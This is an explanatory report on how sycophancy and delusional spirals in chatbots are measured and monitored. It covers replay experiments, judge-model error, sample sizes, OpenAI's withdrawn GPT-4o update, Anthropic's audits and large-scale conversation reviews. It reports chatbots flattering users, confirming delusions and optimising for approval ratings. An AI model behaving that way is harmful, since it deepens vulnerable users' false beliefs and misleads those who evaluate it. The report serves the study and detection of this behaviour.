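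A full reset removes the user's words along with the chatbot's, so it can't show whose words mattered. In 2,973 conversations about ordinary tasks, Li and colleagues kept the user's words and replaced all but the last of the chatbot's replies with "Acknowledged". The average score for the final answer rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. The replacements also made the history much shorter, so for 264 conversations they repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply. Scores rose by 0.068 with the long replacements and 0.069 with the short ones, so the shorter history doesn't seem to explain the gain.

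Blanking the chatbot's earlier replies in transcripts of spirals is only a proposal, but it would be easy to do. If the model then stopped endorsing the delusion, its earlier replies were keeping the delusion going, as the chatbot's strong influence on itself would suggest. If it kept endorsing the delusion, the user's messages were enough to sustain it. Blanking might also work as a remedy, since *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that models often do about as well on real conversations without their own past replies. However, a user in distress might react badly if the chatbot could no longer refer to anything it had told them.

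The shared-delusion view also predicts that the *user's* conviction eases. To test this, researchers would have to clear the memory of real users' chatbots and ask the users every week how sure they are. Some users would tell the new chat the whole story again. If they did so in the first message, there would hardly be a separation, so the researchers would also need to record how much of the story each user brought back.

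### A neutral partner and a planted mistake

The neutral partner suggested earlier, a program that only answers "I see", is still a proposal, but the comparison would be simple. If a simulated user's conviction rises from 20 to 60 with a chatbot and from 20 to 45 with the neutral program, the chatbot accounts for only 15 of the 40 points. Real people would soon stop using such a program, and the test would have to count dropping out as an outcome, because those who stayed might be the most absorbed in their idea.

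A test should also let the model read its own earlier replies, as Sterna and colleagues did. To test recovery from a harmful reply, as Mehta and colleagues recommend, a developer could make two copies of a conversation and edit the tenth reply so that it endorses the delusion in one and gently questions it in the other. The model would then continue each copy, building on its own replies. Comparing the copies at turns 11, 15 and 20 would show whether the model recovers and how quickly.

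### The trend and the worst reply

Many tests, such as ImpactBench, count a conversation as a failure if any reply in it is bad. This makes sense for instructions on self-harm, where one reply is too many, but it means longer conversations fail more often even if the model's replies don't get worse. A model with a constant 2% chance of a bad reply will produce at least one in 18% of ten-reply conversations and 87% of hundred-reply conversations.

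Scoring a chatbot by its worst reply can also miss a real decline. Suppose a judge scores endorsement from 0 to 10 and counts 7 or higher as a failure. A chatbot passes if its ten replies score 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5, but fails if nine score 1 and one scores 8. A line fitted to the first set of scores rises by about half a point per reply, and at that rate it would exceed 7 after five more replies.

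Trend scoring fits a line to the scores across each conversation and averages the slopes. It must also report the starting level, because a chatbot that endorses everything from the first message has a slope of zero. A test of first replies alone would miss failures that appear later. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) collects real conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply broke no requirement but a later one did, and a first-reply test would pass all of them.

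A straight line doesn't fit every model's change over time. In Sterna and colleagues' 30-day script, Claude Opus 4.1 switched abruptly on day 21 from taking the user's ideas at face value to treating them as symptoms. Claude Opus 3 wavered between the two throughout. GPT-5.1 Instant first used clinical terms on day 7 but did so consistently only from day 21, so a test that recorded just the first warning would have dated its recognition two weeks too early. Recognition also didn't guarantee protection, since GPT-5.1 Instant never advised the user to take a break from it.

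A model's behaviour can change even when one measure of it stays flat. The four models that never recognised the illness gave less factual explanation and more emotional support as the days went by. Each model had only one conversation, so a rerun might have shown a different trend.

### What judge models get wrong

Judge models make mistakes, and mistakes flatten a trend. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, give the formula, which holds if the judge's error rates stay constant:

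measured change = (share of real failures caught − share of good replies wrongly flagged) × real change

A team at Meta audited a judge that had been in use for over a year and whose individual checks looked acceptable. On failures that were the chatbot's own fault, the judge scored −0.022, which is no better than chance. Repeated revisions raised the score to 0.550, at which the judge would still show only about half of any real change.

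The judge in *DelusionEval* agreed with human labels 77.9% of the time. Corrected for chance, the agreement was 0.566 out of 1. The researchers had set the judge's cutoffs to keep false alarms low, which usually means missing more real cases.

False alarms matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a judge catches 80% of endorsements and wrongly flags 10% of other replies. If the true rate of endorsement rises from 5% to 10%, the measured rate rises from 13.5% to 17%. When the true rate is 5%, fewer than a third of the flagged replies are real endorsements.

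The problem is worse if the judge's errors change with the length of the conversation. A judge might wrongly flag more replies late in a spiral because the user's messages around them have become strange. If its false alarm rate rose from 10% to 15% while the true rate stayed at 5%, the measured rate would rise by 4.75 points, more than in the previous example, though the chatbot hadn't changed. To rule this out, people have to check the judge's labels separately for early and late turns.

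Showing the judge only one turn at a time would keep its task constant, but Luo and Gao point out that some faults can't be seen in any single turn, such as a chatbot contradicting what it said earlier. In a spiral, a chatbot might drop an objection without acknowledging it. A second judge that reads the whole conversation is needed to find such faults.

Human labels are imperfect too. Sterna and colleagues' four trained raters agreed well about how far a model had recognised the illness (0.76 on a similar scale) but poorly about how much emotional support it gave (0.35). They agreed even less about whether it had told the user to stop and seek help (0.17), until the researchers defined this more strictly. Emotional support matters most for co-rumination, so the co-rumination view may be the hardest to test with labels of any kind.

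### What the model assumes about the user

A chatbot's assumptions about its user might serve as a warning before its replies become harmful. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, from April 2026, models rated nine such assumptions from 0 to 1. The researchers expected six to accompany sycophancy. Four of these were that the user wants validation, emotional support, company or a sense of belonging, and the other two were that the user is right and that the user knows more about the situation than the model does. The remaining three assumptions were that the user wants information, practical help or an objective view.

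They tried this on eight real transcripts, each more than 500 turns long, from six people who had been through delusional spirals. Taken together, the six assumptions linked to sycophancy grew stronger over the conversations for GPT-4o and Gemini (rank correlation with time above 0.65). For Llama-70B, both groups of assumptions weakened, possibly because it handles long contexts less well.

These ratings seem to reflect assumptions that affect a model's replies. The researchers found patterns inside two Llama models that corresponded to the assumptions. For example, when they strengthened the pattern for "wants emotional support", the replies became more validating. Strengthening "wants an objective view" unexpectedly made replies more evasive, so a developer who treated that assumption as reassuring could be misled.

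It is too soon to call this an early sign, because the assumptions would have to change before the replies do, and the study didn't compare their timing. It also had no long, harmless conversations for comparison, so nobody knows how often the method would raise a false alarm. A better test would measure whether the assumptions at turn 50 help to predict endorsement at turn 70, after accounting for endorsement up to turn 50.

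As with simulated users, the model's assumptions about what users want may be accurate. But people don't always want the same thing from an AI as from a person. For a set of Reddit posts about personal conflicts, people expected mainly comfort or reassurance 68% of the time if the question was for other people and 54% of the time if it was for an AI. A widening gap between the model's assumptions and what users report wanting might be a better warning than the assumptions alone.

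Asking a model for its assumptions can make its next reply more sycophantic. A developer could avoid this by asking in a separate copy of the conversation, which gave similar trends in simulations.

### How many conversations it takes

Suppose a chatbot endorses delusions in 5% of replies at the start of a conversation and in 10% after 100 turns. A tester scores one reply from each of *n* conversations at the start and one from each of *n* others at the later depth. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, the tester needs roughly

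n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. The result is about 430 conversations at each depth. If the rate rises steadily, a shorter test has a much smaller difference to detect.

| Turns after the start | Rate of endorsement | Conversations needed at each depth |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 10% | 430 |
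| 50 | 7.5% | 1,500 |
| 20 | 6% | 8,200 |
| 10 | 5.5% | 31,000 |

After ten turns the rate has risen by only half a point, a tenth of the rise after 100 turns. Detecting this smaller rise takes about 70 times as many conversations, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. The longer test also needs fewer replies in total, 43,000 for 430 conversations of 100 turns compared with 310,000 for 31,000 conversations of ten turns. It saves less computing than those totals suggest, because a model normally has to process a longer context for each late reply.

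Judge errors increase the number of conversations needed. With the judge that catches 80% of endorsements and wrongly flags 10% of other replies, the 100-turn comparison needs about 1,650 conversations at each depth instead of 430. Scoring the same conversations at both depths can lower this number, because each conversation is then compared with itself.

The formula also assumes that the conversations are independent, but conversations from the same person are not. *DelusionEval* has 589 histories from 18 people, or about 33 each. If results from the same person had a modest correlation of 0.1 (an invented figure), the 589 histories would provide about as much information as 140 independent ones. Simulated conversations built from a few characters have the same problem.

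When failures are rare, a tester may find none. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which is therefore the 95% upper bound. No failures in 300 conversations means the rate is probably below 1%. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 conversations without a failure, and at that rate a product with a billion users could still harm 100,000 of them. If the judge misses a fifth of real failures, the bound rises to 3.75/n.

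Three versions of GPT-5.4 scored 0.0% in *DelusionEval* for helping with violence or self-harm. The test has at most 50 windows for each of these two behaviours. Even if all 100 were independent, a score of 0.0% would be compatible with a true failure rate of 3%.

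## What developers check before and after release

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. It had passed several checks before release, but none tested specifically for sycophancy.

### How the GPT-4o update got through

OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short first account, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It gave more detail a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

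Before a release, OpenAI ran a model on fixed sets of test questions, had in-house experts chat with it, checked its safety and tried it out on a small number of users. The fixed tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts felt its behaviour was slightly off, but sycophancy was not explicitly on their list of things to check, and some were more concerned about tone and style. The safety tests that could stop a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance, but hadn't made that research part of the release process. The company gave the good test results and user data more weight than a few experts' impressions, and released the model.

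The user trial was a weaker check than it seemed because OpenAI judged it by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating the update had added as a training signal. A model that had learned to get good ratings would naturally do well in the trial.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block a launch over problems of behaviour or personality, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement. Those changes might well have stopped the April update. But removing that update evidently wasn't enough to prevent a spiral. Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT about pi on 6 May, a week after the rollback, so he was presumably talking to the earlier version, which OpenAI had called more balanced.

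### OpenAI's tests of sensitive conversations

Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described work with more than 170 clinicians on three kinds of conversation. OpenAI wrote guides to good and bad replies for each kind and used them to train a new version of GPT-5. Clinicians then compared the new model's replies with GPT-4o's, and an automated test compared the new model with the previous GPT-5.

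| Kind of conversation | Fall in undesired replies from GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | Good replies, previous GPT-5 | Good replies, new GPT-5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% | 50% | 97% |

In the automated test for psychosis and mania, the share of bad replies fell from 73% to 8%, a relative drop of 89%. OpenAI estimated a 65% drop in real use. The two figures needn't match because the test used deliberately difficult conversations, but the company also used the same guides for training and scoring, which may have inflated the improvement in the test.

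The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of replies. If half the replies were undesirable, raters who guessed would agree 50% of the time, so this is only about halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. OpenAI also tested long conversations and estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in them, but it reported that figure only for self-harm and suicide. A slowly growing delusion is a different problem because no single message has to contain an obviously dangerous request.

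The estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania comes from the same post. OpenAI found such signs in 0.01% of messages, and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15% of users. It warned that small measurement errors matter a lot when the signs are so rare. If its software wrongly flagged two users in 10,000, they would make up more than a quarter of the 0.07%. The 0.07% also cannot be compared with Vanderbilt's 0.013%, because Vanderbilt counted only patients whose psychosis the raters had linked to a chatbot.

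### Two Anthropic tests that disagree

In December 2025, Anthropic published results for its Claude 4.5 models from two kinds of test. In the first, which it calls an automated audit, another Claude model plays a user in a worrying scenario, a judge model grades the conversation, and people spot-check the judge. The new models scored 70% to 85% lower than the older Claude Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouragement of delusions.

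The other test was a form of transcript replay, in which Anthropic had new Claude models continue real conversations that users had with older models and shared through the feedback button. In conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. But in a broad set of older conversations that might have involved sycophancy, Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately only 10% of the time, compared with 16.5% for Sonnet 4.5 and 37% for the small Haiku 4.5.

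Anthropic hadn't picked out conversations in which the older model had gone wrong, so there may often have been little to correct. That makes the 10% hard to interpret by itself, but it doesn't explain why Haiku did so much better than Opus. Anthropic's explanation is that it trained Haiku to push back more, sometimes to a degree users could find excessive, and toned this down in Opus to make it warmer.

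The audit starts with a new conversation, while the replay starts after the chatbot has written a lot. A model that avoids starting a spiral may therefore still be poor at leaving one, and a developer who ran only the audit would miss this weakness. Such a weakness would fit Mehta and colleagues' finding that chatbots' own earlier messages influence them more than the user's do.

The companies' tests also differ in length and in where the user's messages come from.

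| Test | Length | User's messages |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, difficult conversations | No number given | Chosen because they tend to produce bad replies |
| OpenAI, long conversations | No number given | Based on real situations |
| Anthropic, single messages | One message | Invented |
| Anthropic, audit | Dozens of exchanges | Written by another Claude model |
| Anthropic, replay | Joins a conversation partway | Written by real users |

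Neither company named a score that would block a release when describing these tests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in its system cards, which it publishes with new models, that Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. It released the models and largely dealt with the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation on the claude.ai website.

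The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 cites thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for harmful manipulation, but none for user well-being. The card's mental health section covers suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. In late September, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described that model's mental health results as comparable to those of Opus 5. Comparing a model with its predecessor can reveal a sudden decline, but it doesn't show that either model is good enough.

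### Testing the model or testing the product

Anthropic ran its December 2025 tests on suicide and self-harm without the system prompt, to see the model's own tendencies more clearly. That is a reasonable way to judge the effects of training, but most people use the finished product, which can behave quite differently from the model behind the API.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared how GPT-4o and GPT-5 behave in ChatGPT and through the API, using 14 opening prompts and the simulated user from Spiral-Bench. Research assistants pasted the simulated user's messages into ChatGPT by hand for 20 turns. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, and it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT. For GPT-5 the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. OpenAI's documentation presents these API versions as a way to evaluate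 how ChatGPT behaves, so one would expect a closer match.

The exact ratios are uncertain because each combination had only 14 conversations and agreement between the human graders was fairly modest (a correlation of 0.41). The study also shows why developers should check when a model suggests outside help. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested it about equally often, but GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and GPT-5 near the end, when the simulated user was likely to need it more.

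In a larger comparison, *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) sent Reddit posts about personal conflicts to four chatbots, each from a different company, and collected 57,000 replies. They checked whether the replies validated the user, softened criticism, accepted the user's account or sided with whichever party was asking. The table combines all four behaviors.

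| Chatbot | Sycophantic on the website | Sycophantic through the API |
|---|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

Not all of this agreeableness is harmful, since softened criticism can be good manners. Each conversation was also only one message long. Still, on three of the four companies' websites, the chatbot was clearly more agreeable than the model behind it. Klem and Peters couldn't identify the cause, which may be that companies instruct their products to be warm.

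Yet Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai than through the API without a system prompt. The two results cover different models and behaviours, and a product may well be both better at refusing dangerous requests and quicker to take the user's side. Tests on the bare model could then overstate a chatbot's problems with self-harm and understate its sycophancy. Because the gap changes direction between models, developers can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment and have to test the product as well.

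Outside researchers have to paste messages by hand or, like Klem and Peters, write software that operates a web browser. A developer can test its own product without these workarounds. It could also test memory, which neither study did, although Jain and Park found that stored memories can make a model much more agreeable.

### What 1.5 million conversations contained

Once a model is in use, a developer can look at real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for disempowerment, which they define as a conversation leaving someone with less accurate beliefs, or with judgements or actions that don't reflect their own values. A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so they assessed the potential for such harm, from none to severe. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations,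 such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest.

Severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality, which includes confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. Signs that the user had come to believe the distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations. Some users acted on it by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages.

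The 0.076% figure is less certain than the sample size suggests. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but by that measure "moderate" and "severe" count as a match. Moderate cases were about five times as common as severe ones. If the model had rated a tenth of the moderate cases as severe, those errors would make up more than half of the severe total.

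Sharma and colleagues grouped 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorting reality into 132 clusters. In most clusters, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. Typically, the user asked for confirmation, Claude gave it and the user built on it. Claude rarely invented things outright. This is some of the best evidence that the pattern occurs outside groups of people who have reported harm. But models both wrote and analyzed the summaries behind this finding, and nobody measured the change turn by turn.

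User ratings would not have revealed the problem. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. According to Anthropic, approval fell below average when people seemed to have acted on Claude's judgements or scripts, but stayed high when they had adopted a false belief and apparently acted on it. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update relied partly on similar ratings.

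Developers can also use what they learn from monitoring to train later models. Anthropic added training data on relationship guidance, then measured half as much sycophancy in Claude Opus 4.7 as in Opus 4.6 when people asked about relationships.

### Catching a spiral while it is happening

Claude.ai runs a classifier that scans active conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts and shows the user a banner with sources of help. OpenAI sends some sensitive conversations to safer models and reminds people to take breaks in long sessions. But Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss a pattern that builds up over time.

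Counting flagged replies across a whole conversation would help, because one agreeable reply means little. When Steven Adler ran OpenAI's classifiers on one of Brooks's conversations, they flagged most of ChatGPT's messages. A running count could have detected that pattern within a day or two.

Some cases will come to light only when somebody reports them. Dohnány and colleagues propose a reporting platform modelled on drug safety monitoring, where doctors and patients report suspected side effects after a medicine goes on sale. Such reports can reveal problems that trials were too small or too short to detect, but they can't show how common those problems are, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported and news coverage can cause a surge in reports. A useful report about a chatbot would also need to include the date and the product, since a model's behaviour can change while its name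 stays the same.

Laws have so far focused on other dangers. Anthropic's formal risk assessments follow California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but they cover systemic risks, while a spiral usually harms one person at a time. SB 243, a California law on companion chatbots, is more relevant. From July 2027, it requires operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, though those figures wouldn't capture delusions without suicidal thoughts.

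### The privacy objection

All this monitoring involves software reading conversations that people may regard as private, and some might stop confiding in a chatbot if they thought about it. To protect privacy, Sharma and colleagues had models read the conversations. The researchers saw summaries of groups of similar conversations, and nobody looked at a user's messages without permission. But privacy rules also limited the analysis to one transcript at a time, so a belief that grew over three weeks of separate chats would have looked like a set of unrelated conversations.

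Software can also respond without anyone reading the conversation, as the suicide banner does. This works well for mild measures, because a needless banner does little harm. Human review is harder to justify. A detector that flagged 90% of the 560,000 weekly ChatGPT users who show signs of psychosis or mania, and 1% of everyone else, would flag about 8.5 million people a week, 94% of them wrongly.

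To follow users over time, a company could store a score for each conversation and delete the text. That would expose less, but a running record of how deluded someone seems is still sensitive medical information, which a court could demand or a hacker could steal. Asking for consent would address much of the privacy concern, but it would also exclude some of the users who most need to be followed, since someone who believes a security agency is watching them is unlikely to agree.
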